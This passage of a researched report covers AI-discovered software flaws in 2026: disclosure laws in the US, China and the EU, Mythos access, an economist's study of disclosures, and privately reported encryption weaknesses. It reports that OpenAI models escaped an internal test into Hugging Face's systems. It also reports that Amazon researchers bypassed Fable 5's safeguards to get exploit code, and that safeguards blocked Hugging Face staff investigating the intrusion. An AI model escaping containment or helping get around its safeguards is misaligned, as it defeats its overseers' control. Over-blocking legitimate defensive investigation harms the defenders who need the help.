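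The law protects a report only if the sender meets its conditions. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The law's sharing procedures are also meant to pass information quickly to several departments, including Defense, so NSA staff could read a report that they were not allowed to use for attack.

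The law had lapsed in September 2025, and by the time Gold Eagle opened, Congress had revived it only for short periods, the last of which ran to September 30, 2026. A senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The official was thinking of the companies, which the law shields from lawsuits over what they share. A lapse would also remove the law's limits on how the government can use new reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggested that contracts between the government and participants could fill the gap. Such a contract could include a promise by the government not to use reports for attack.

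Reports could also reach the Defense Department through the CERT Coordination Center, which is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The department sponsors the institute. K&L Gates noted that research centres like the institute must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which could conflict with the confidentiality companies expect when they submit information. These centres must also be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which is why governments trust them with other people's secrets. There is no public evidence that the department has used its position to obtain flaw reports.

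The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers little protection here, because it stops applying to a flaw once Gold Eagle tells the maker.

### China's two-day rule

Under Chinese rules that took effect on September 1, 2021, makers of software and network equipment must report a flaw in a product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report covers the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. Makers must also repair the flaw promptly and tell users how to protect themselves, which is more than American law requires of most companies.

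The rules also restrict everyone else who finds a flaw. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the maker. A Chinese researcher who found the missing size check could tell the American X-ray company, but not Gold Eagle.

The ministry showed early on that it expected compliance. In November 2021 an employee of Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used in a vast number of programs, to the tool's volunteer maintainers. This followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

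The rules direct the industry ministry to share reports with the police ministry's notification centre and with CNCERT, the national response team. They don't mention the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which runs many of the country's hacking operations. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that CNCERT shares flaw reports with partners that include a Beijing office of the state security ministry, as well as a university and a security company that have links to military hacking.

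Their work shows who has access, but does not trace a particular flaw from a maker's report to an attack. In 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the reporting rules had probably contributed. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but those hackers were also becoming more skilled, and researchers were getting better at detecting zero-days.

In November 2018, before the 2021 rules existed, a researcher won $200,000 at a Chinese hacking contest for a way to take over an iPhone. Apple released a fix within two months or so, in January 2019. According to MIT Technology Review, the US government concluded that Chinese intelligence had already used the same method against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before the fix came out. The 2021 rules give the state a regular supply of the kind of flaw it had previously got from a contest.

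Some reported flaws therefore probably reach Chinese intelligence officers before a patch exists. If the X-ray company reports a flaw on January 13 and finishes its patch on March 22, the officers could have 68 days to use the flaw against American hospitals.

The rules also apply to foreign companies that sell network products in China. As worded, they could require such a company to report a flaw that Mythos finds in its software to the ministry within two days. A programme meant to keep American software safe could therefore end up supplying flaws to Chinese intelligence. Few companies say publicly how they handle this.

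Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked for evidence that Chinese makers had become more secretive in response to Mythos and found none. Chinese technology companies published more of their own flaws after Project Glasswing began. But this doesn't show what the state did with those flaws before publication, because companies must first report them to the state within two days.

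### Europe's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for most products containing software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw. A researcher's good-faith demonstration of a flaw doesn't trigger this duty.

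The act leaves out regulated medical devices, but a program that only carries images between hospitals might not count as one. Suppose the X-ray program is covered, and on February 1 the company confirms that criminals are exploiting the missing size check. The company must send an early warning by February 2. By February 4 it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps users can take. If the patch comes out on March 22, a final report is due by April 5. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

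The reports go through a single platform to ENISA and to the response team of one member state, usually the one where the company has its main EU base. That team passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. In the X-ray case, officials in perhaps a dozen countries could learn of the flaw more than six weeks before the patch.

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of agencies would have access to a constantly updated collection of unpatched flaws. Hackers would try to steal it, they wrote, and governments could use it for spying. They also feared that researchers would be less willing to report flaws to makers. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and wanted the deadline to start only when users had a way to protect themselves.

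The EU kept the 24-hour deadline and did not adopt the ban, but it did add some safeguards. The early warning needs hardly any technical detail. A maker can say how sensitive its information is, and the response team that first receives a report can delay passing it on for good security reasons. In exceptional cases, even ENISA gets only an outline until the danger has passed.

The EU's collection should also be much smaller than the others. Google counted 75 zero-days that attackers used in 2024, across all makers. Even if AI has multiplied that figure, the EU would receive at most hundreds of exploited flaws a year, whereas Anthropic alone has reported thousands of flaws to open-source maintainers. But every flaw on the EU's list is known to work, because somebody has already broken into a system with it, so a spy could learn more from a few of them than from a much larger number of untested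 reports.

There is still a good argument for early reporting. In the X-ray case, criminals are already exploiting the flaw, so secrecy no longer protects the hospitals. A response team that knows about the attacks can tell hospitals to disconnect the program or block suspicious images weeks before the patch arrives. The experts' proposal would have delayed that warning in cases where users have no other protection.

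### Theft

Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot". A thief who broke into it could get the flaws in a thousand software projects without having to break into each one.

Intruders have broken into smaller collections of flaws kept by software makers. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had got into its private bug database with the password of a trusted user, who had reused it on another website. The intruder read 185 restricted reports, 53 of them about severe flaws. Ten of those flaws were still unpatched at the time, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one flaw to attack Firefox users. Reuters reported in 2017 that skilled hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal bug database about four years earlier, and that the company had never told the public.

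The agencies behind Gold Eagle have had security problems of their own. Moussouris noted that keys to CISA's cloud accounts had sat in a public code repository for six months. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took some systems offline in November 2026 after an intrusion. American officials have also accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. None of these incidents is known to have involved Gold Eagle, but they suggest that its managers should plan for a break-in.

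The damage from a theft depends on how many flaws the store holds, which is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each is kept. If Gold Eagle received 500 valid reports a week and kept the details for 90 days, a thief would find about 6,400. If it passed each report to the maker and deleted the technical details after five days, the thief would find about 360.

Deleting details makes it harder for staff to recognise duplicates. The hashes that Anthropic publishes would not solve this, because two people describing the same flaw use different words and so produce different hashes. Gold Eagle could instead hash only the name of the faulty function, the small unit of code that contains the mistake, but a thief with a copy of the program could hash every function name in it and look for a match. A sensible compromise would be to keep the product, severity and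 date in the central store, and leave the technical details with the maker once staff have checked the report. Anyone who suspected a duplicate could then ask the maker.

### Diversion to attack

Locking up and deleting reports does little to stop officials who are allowed to read them from exploiting the flaws. If an NSA officer opens the X-ray report on January 12, the agency has more than two months to use the flaw, without having to steal the report.

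There is no public evidence that this has happened with Gold Eagle. But participation is voluntary, so a maker or researcher who merely suspects that the government will use a reported flaw as a weapon can stop sending reports. The government would then lose warnings about many flaws in exchange for the use of a few, and an agency with a model like Mythos could probably find others to replace those few. China's government faces less of this problem because makers there must report flaws.

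One remedy is to keep the people who receive reports apart from the people who hack. For Gold Eagle, this would mean that CISA and the coordination center handled unpatched flaws and the NSA saw none of the technical details before a patch came out. The NSA defends military networks and knows better than anyone which flaws foreign hackers are using, so cutting it off could make the ranking worse. To reduce that risk, the NSA could still give Gold Eagle a list of the products and techniques that foreign hackers favour, and Gold Eagle's staff could compare it with their queue. The NSA's defenders could get the same protective advice as a hospital, since following that advice usually doesn't require knowing how to exploit the flaw.

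Separating the collection of flaw reports from surveillance is harder where one organisation does both. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, and in the EU each government decides where to place its response team. Hungary's, for example, has been part of a secret service that also carries out surveillance. A flaw reported under the Cyber Resilience Act can reach every country where the product is sold, so protection depends on the country with the weakest separation.

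A legal ban on offensive use, like the one the European experts wanted, would help where governments can't or won't separate the jobs, but AI has made such a ban harder to enforce. If the NSA used the missing size check against a foreign clinic in February, it could say its own analysts had found the flaw with Mythos. That would be believable, because people with similar models keep finding the same flaws.

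Access logs could settle some of these disputes. A log of who opened the X-ray report, and when, would show whether anyone at the NSA had read it before the agency began using the flaw. Logs also help after a theft. Without its records, Mozilla could not have told users what the intruder had read. Logs work less well if the agency under suspicion keeps them, or if an official who has read a report describes it to a colleague. An inspector from outside the agencies would need a copy of the log and the authority to compare it with the flaws that the NSA uses. Britain already has a judge who reviews how GCHQ decides which flaws to keep, and the US would need to give someone similar access.

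## Who was protected first, and what followed

A company with access to a strong model can search its own software for flaws and does not have to wait for an outsider or a clearinghouse to report them. In 2026 Anthropic mostly decided who got that access first, though the Trump administration intervened twice.

### The order of access

| From | Who | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Many of the launch partners | Mythos Preview |
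| April 7 | All eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 unnamed organisations | Mythos Preview |
| May 19 | IBM | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | A few Glasswing members | Mythos 5 |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards |
| June 12 | Nobody | Both new models switched off |
| June 26 | Some US organisations | Mythos 5 again |
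| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Fable 5 again |
| October | Security teams that pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.1 |

Most of the launch partners make operating systems, browsers, cloud services or network equipment that other companies depend on. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. The June group added more power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a small number of places. The X-ray company might qualify, since 3,000 hospitals treat a great many people, but Anthropic would first have to know it existed.

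The public release of Fable 5 helped defenders much less than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small automated systems called classifiers check users' requests. They block requests to find or exploit flaws, and many probably harmless ones, and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in building working exploits, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and Mythos Preview 57.2. In July, a programmer at the X-ray company could therefore write code with Anthropic's newest model but had to use a weaker one to search for flaws.

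The administration first intervened in April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies. Officials were concerned about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). About five weeks later, Anthropic added twice that number of organisations, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others. Either the capacity problem was solved quickly or capacity was never the main objection. The 70 companies went without access for at least those five weeks, while the existing partners were finding thousands of flaws.

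### The order against foreign users

The second intervention came on Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, Kahn (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

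Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and said that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have contradicted it.

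The security experts' letter against the order, organised by Alex Stamos of Corridor, went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director that Sunday. By Tuesday it had nearly 150 signatures. The signatories argued that the bypass only let Fable 5 review code for security mistakes, which defenders do every day, SC Media reported. Many of them said they regularly used other models for such work, according to the Associated Press. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

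If Mythos is "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, as the signatories wrote, defenders lose less when it disappears, which weakens the letter's case. Their better point was that the government had removed a model for doing something that competing models could also do. In the government's defence, officials who hear that a powerful model's safeguards have failed may have to act before they know how badly, and switching the model back on is easier than undoing an attack.

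On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, GovCon Wire reported. It lifted the controls four days later, while Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its other partners, including those abroad. Those partners probably lost little, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking. But a foreign electricity company now knew that the US government could cut off its access overnight. Aspen Digital noted that organisations have to plan for losing access to frontier models.

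The settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### Who came late or never

About 7,200 people and teams outside the launch partners received credit for finding at least one published flaw in 2024. Many of them search other companies' software for bounties. Anthropic gave none of these outside researchers Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic said it would expand a programme that gives vetted organisations access for specific defensive tasks. It had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations by then, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

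In July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, ran into the limits of public access. OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, the safeguards blocked their requests, Aspen Digital reported. A safeguard that checks only the request can't easily distinguish an attacker from someone investigating an attack. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

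A small water utility would need more than access to Mythos. Many defenders have never done vulnerability research, as Aspen Digital pointed out, and cannot judge whether a model's output describes a real flaw. The utility also runs mostly software made by other companies, which it cannot repair. It would probably gain more from having its suppliers search their products than from having its own account.

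Chinese and Russian companies could never get access to Mythos. Anthropic did not offer its models in either country, and in September 2025, months before the launch, it also barred companies with majority owners in such countries, wherever they operate. The exclusion also affects people outside China who use routers, cameras and laptops from Chinese companies. But there was a strong reason for it, because China's two-day reporting rule would have required those companies to report whatever Mythos found in their products to a Chinese ministry before the patch was ready.

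### What the first firms published

Microsoft published far more flaws after April than before, but that alone does not show that Mythos caused the increase. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, therefore compared firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. The first group was IBM and the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic as one of the twelve. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. The study covered October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

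The method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group changed and attributes the gap between the two changes to the model. In simplified form, Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for Microsoft always publishing more than Tenda. The month effect removes anything that raised or lowered the count everywhere. The remaining number, β, came out at 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. For an average Glasswing firm, which had published 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more.

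The result held when Mosk left out any single Glasswing firm, and Mosk found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier. Adding Russian firms changed almost nothing, since the nine in the sample contributed only ten flaws.

Two other checks gave smaller effects. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Adobe and Intel, the increase was about 40%, though that comparison stopped in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Because Chinese firms had also lacked Anthropic's earlier models, Mosk separated out the period since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, which reduced the increase linked to Mythos to about 63%. That may be too low, because this method counts the partners' early use of Mythos in March towards Opus. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the "more than doubled" figure comes from one particular comparison.

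Oracle is a good reason for caution in comparing launch partners with other companies. It was not a launch partner, and before April it published about 28 flaws a month. From June to September it averaged more than 700 a month, more than either Microsoft or Google. Oracle may have been one of the unnamed organisations that joined in June, or it may have used another company's model.

The additional flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and subtle mistakes that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as those that crash a program. The firms were also doing more than publishing old reports. The median time between reserving a flaw's catalogue number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Before the launch, the average firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month, and afterwards they found about 32.

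Firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that records when it tells a maker about a flaw and when the fix ships. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But these figures cover only flaws that had been fixed and published. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May, so the backlog of unfixed flaws could be growing even if repair times have not changed.

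### Outside researchers moved on

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to find a flaw in a given month, so they had switched targets.

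This is good for companies that had no access to Mythos, because experienced researchers began searching their code instead. But the effect on each researcher was small. Those who had done most of their work on Glasswing products each found about one fewer flaw in them every two years, and part of that decline may have begun before the launch.

Outsiders' vulnerability reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Mosk's data do not show why these newcomers arrived, but publicly available models had made it much easier to start looking for vulnerabilities.

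### A smaller share and the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' published flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

Suppose the firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. With Mythos, the firms publish 2,800 and attackers again exploit 14. The share falls to 0.5%, but customers face attacks through as many flaws as before. Mosk calls this dilution. In the actual data, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

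The number of zero-days used in attacks didn't fall, as it should have if the firms had been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, so it would be wrong to say that early access cut attacks by two thirds. It may be too soon to tell whether early access reduces attacks, because attackers use only about four zero-days a month in the firms' products and probably prepared many of this summer's before April.

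The unchanged number is still reassuring, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and thousands of extra disclosures could have led to many more attacks. Published exploit code increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attackers do not seem to have used more of it. Perhaps they can run only a limited number of attacks and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, AI could let them run more, and every unpatched computer would still have the extra flaws.

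Mosk treats the fall in the share as suggestive. The result about the number comes from the comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms, which rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Chinese firms are a poor comparison for exploitation because the first evidence of an attack on their products appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms.

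Some limits affect the whole study. Anthropic chose large companies with strong security teams, and with any good tool these might have improved faster than a Chinese router maker. Chinese firms publish under different rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. The study stops when a maker releases a patch, so it cannot show how many computers became safer.

The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which matched the rate for all flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). With only 14 cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Glasswing had also been running for less than half of the period, and attackers had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

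If AI-found flaws are as attractive to attackers as other flaws, finding and publishing many more of them should eventually increase attacks. Mosk's figures show no such increase so far, but both data sets are too small to settle the question.

### The model or the money

In June, notable technology organisations published about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The count has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of the surge's size than of its cause.

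Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considered whether older models could have found the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search. It concluded that Mythos was clearly better at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its lead at finding flaws was less certain. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other partners were much more impressed, and Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages at finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

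If money accounts for much of the surge, companies outside Glasswing could have used models already on sale to find many of the same flaws. But a small software maker would have had to pay for the search and for people to check the results, while the launch partners, among the richest companies in the world, had credits from Anthropic.

### Who benefited besides the partners

When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone's software, every owner who installs the update benefits. Fixes by Microsoft, Google and Cisco also protect their users, so early access protected far more people than those at the 200 or so organisations that had it. Some Glasswing members pass on less of the benefit. In Mosk's data, for example, JPMorganChase published no flaws. If it used Mythos mainly on its own systems, that helped its customers but not those of other banks.

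A hospital uses Windows, a browser and network equipment, whose makers may have been searching their code with Mythos since March. It also uses the X-ray program, whose maker was not a launch partner. The hospital is safer than it was, but an attacker who finds the missing size check in the X-ray program can exploit it even if Windows has no flaws.

The hospital also has to install the repairs. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, up from the previous record of 206 in June. One update can carry hundreds of fixes, so the work does not grow in proportion to their number, but installation does not seem to be getting faster. Aspen Digital reported that the median time to fully resolve flaws on CISA's list of those being exploited had risen from 32 days to 43. For the 500 hospitals that never patch, early access mostly meant that more of their weaknesses became public.

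### How long a head start lasts

A head start helps defenders until attackers can get a comparable model. Attackers may steal access to a closed model or bypass its safeguards, but downloading an open-weight model is simpler. GLM-5.2 came out in June, four to seven months behind the frontier by AISI's estimate. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Aspen Digital reported that AISI and CAISI tested it together and placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest frontier models. A researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws.

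A gap of four to seven months from April 7 would have brought open models level with Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Suppose the X-ray company joined Glasswing on June 2 and found the missing size check two weeks later. Its patch takes 70 days, as before, so it comes out on August 25, and half the hospitals have installed it by late September. If the gap is seven months, those hospitals are safe about six weeks before attackers can download an equally good model. If it is four months, attackers have the model before the patch comes out. If the company got access only in October, its patch would be too late in both cases.

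The lead over open models probably varies by task. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's result, and open models also did badly in the test on Windows without source code. Yet the security startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Defenders can therefore do much of their work with older models. Attackers also need working exploits, so they may have to wait longer for a good enough open model. Some attackers will manage with less capable models. In July the security company Sysdig described ransomware run by an AI agent that rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds when an attempt failed.

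Each new closed model gives some companies another head start, and they are likely to be the same large companies as before. On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

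During a pause in general release, Anthropic could still give new models to selected partners. If it does, those partners' lead over its other customers will grow, while the developers of open-weight models continue to catch up. Small companies and independent researchers may then get their next big improvement from a Chinese model that attackers can download on the same day.

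## The encryption weaknesses reported privately to the US government in 2026

The X-ray company could repair the missing size check in 70 days because the mistake was in its own program. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to deal with. Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it, and a few methods protect most of the world's websites, phones and banks. If the mathematics of one method is weak, no patch can repair it, and everyone who uses it has to switch to another.

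In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected people to use AI models to attack widely used encryption. It had not yet resolved how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in that encryption, CyberScoop reported, and by the autumn the company knew of such a flaw.

### What elliptic-curve cryptography protects

The reports concern elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if a stranger sees everything they send, and lets a sender sign a message so that others can check where it came from. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) listed web browsing, online messaging, crypto wallets and banking apps among the uses of this cryptography. Suppose the X-ray program uses it to send images between hospitals, and the company uses it to sign updates so that hospital computers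 can reject fakes.

To agree on a key, both hospitals start from the same public point on a curve, *G*, and a rule for adding points. One hospital's computer picks a secret whole number, *a*, which can be 78 digits long. It adds up *a* copies of *G* and sends the result, *A*. The other hospital's computer picks its own secret number, *b*, and sends *B*, the sum of *b* copies of *G*. The first computer then adds up *a* copies of *B*, and the second adds up *b* copies of *A*. Both get the same point, *ab* copies of *G*, and they turn it into the key.

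A computer can add up that many copies in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling (2 copies, 4, 8 and so on). A stranger who sees G, A and B would have to work backwards from A to a, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut for that. On a 256-bit curve, the usual size, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years.

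The stranger can still save A, B and the scrambled image. If someone finds a faster method in 2035, the stranger can use it on the saved copy, even if the hospitals switched to better encryption years earlier. In its December advice, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

Signatures carry a different risk, which begins only when someone breaks the method. An attacker who worked out the X-ray company's secret signing number in 2035, for example, could from then on send hospitals malicious software that their computers would accept as a genuine patch.

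### Who knew, and what they published

On December 2, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the cryptography. The same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes as a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography and the older method RSA, but nobody is known to have built one.

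*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call that day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

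On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves as the source. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Two days later, The New York Times cited sources who said that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the discovery in November, according to Tangermann. If OpenAI already knew there was something to find, its discovery was less independent than the companies' word "separately" suggests. Either way, two laboratories found the weakness within weeks of each other, so an intelligence agency can no longer assume that others will take decades to repeat a discovery in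 pure mathematics.

Mozilla had to plan without the details because, it said, nobody had shared the discovery with it. It said it understood that there had been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used encryption method with ordinary computers (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement on December 3 that didn't name any affected method. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that, as he understood it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and outside experts who speak up risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers.

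Mozilla can protect its users without knowing how the attack works, because the advice is to switch to the new encryption methods regardless of the details. With an ordinary software flaw, the maker needs the details to write a patch. With these encryption weaknesses, secrecy mainly makes it hard to judge how urgent the switch is and which systems should switch first.

Some of the confusion arose because on November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer, and an independent panel of cryptographers found that it required far more computing power than methods that were already impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had reported privately were unrelated to this attack and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

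### How serious the weakness is

The three agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used encryption software, suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the wording could fit an attack that already works but that few organisations can afford. The NSA's list of methods to look for covers elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits but not RSA, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and 384-bit curves as stopgaps. Valsorda concluded from this that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

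Garrett (2026) cautioned in *What do we do with keys?* that a method's absence from the NSA's approved list doesn't by itself mean it is insecure, because the agency typically recommends only one method of each kind. Matishak and Martin (2026) also noted in *Feds* that the guidance never calls the methods it lists broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway. But the Times report supports Valsorda's reading about elliptic curves. The NSA would also be unlikely to recommend the stopgaps for America's own secrets if it knew that others could break them. Prince was more cautious and told people to assume that RSA was affected as well.

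Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was "broken". He pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from other people, calling a method broken once any attack takes fewer steps than expected. If the new attack took 2^110 steps instead of 2^128, the imaginary machine would still need about 41 million years, but at 2^80 steps it would need two weeks. Nobody has published the real figure, and the official statements are compatible with a wide range.

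The companies' plans are the best public clue to how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, starting with critical systems. They know what the attack can do and are spending money to move sooner. But Rob Joyce, who used to run the NSA's hacking unit, thought people were reading too much into the advice, which he called a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

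### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang (2026) suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA has known of the weakness for a decade. The agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 but kept the larger P-384. This is thin evidence, because choosing a larger curve is also an ordinary precaution. Soghoian thought that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA knew. He also argued that the government's equities process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, so the NSA may never have had to consult other departments about such a discovery.

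An agency gives up less by reporting an encryption weakness than by reporting a software flaw. A patch for the X-ray program would end the NSA's access to a foreign clinic, but if the NSA helped everyone abandon 256-bit curves, it could still decrypt whatever it had recorded before its targets switched.

The NSA has kept an attack on encryption secret before. In the mid-1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data in 1977. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher's substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another. It also pushed for a shorter key, and the two settled on 56 bits instead of 64. Neither explained how they had chosen the tables, and many researchers suspected a back door.

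In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to recover a cipher's key by comparing how it encrypts pairs of similar messages. The attack worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES, whose tables seemed to have been chosen to resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, IBM had kept the reasons for the design secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that was powerful against many ciphers.

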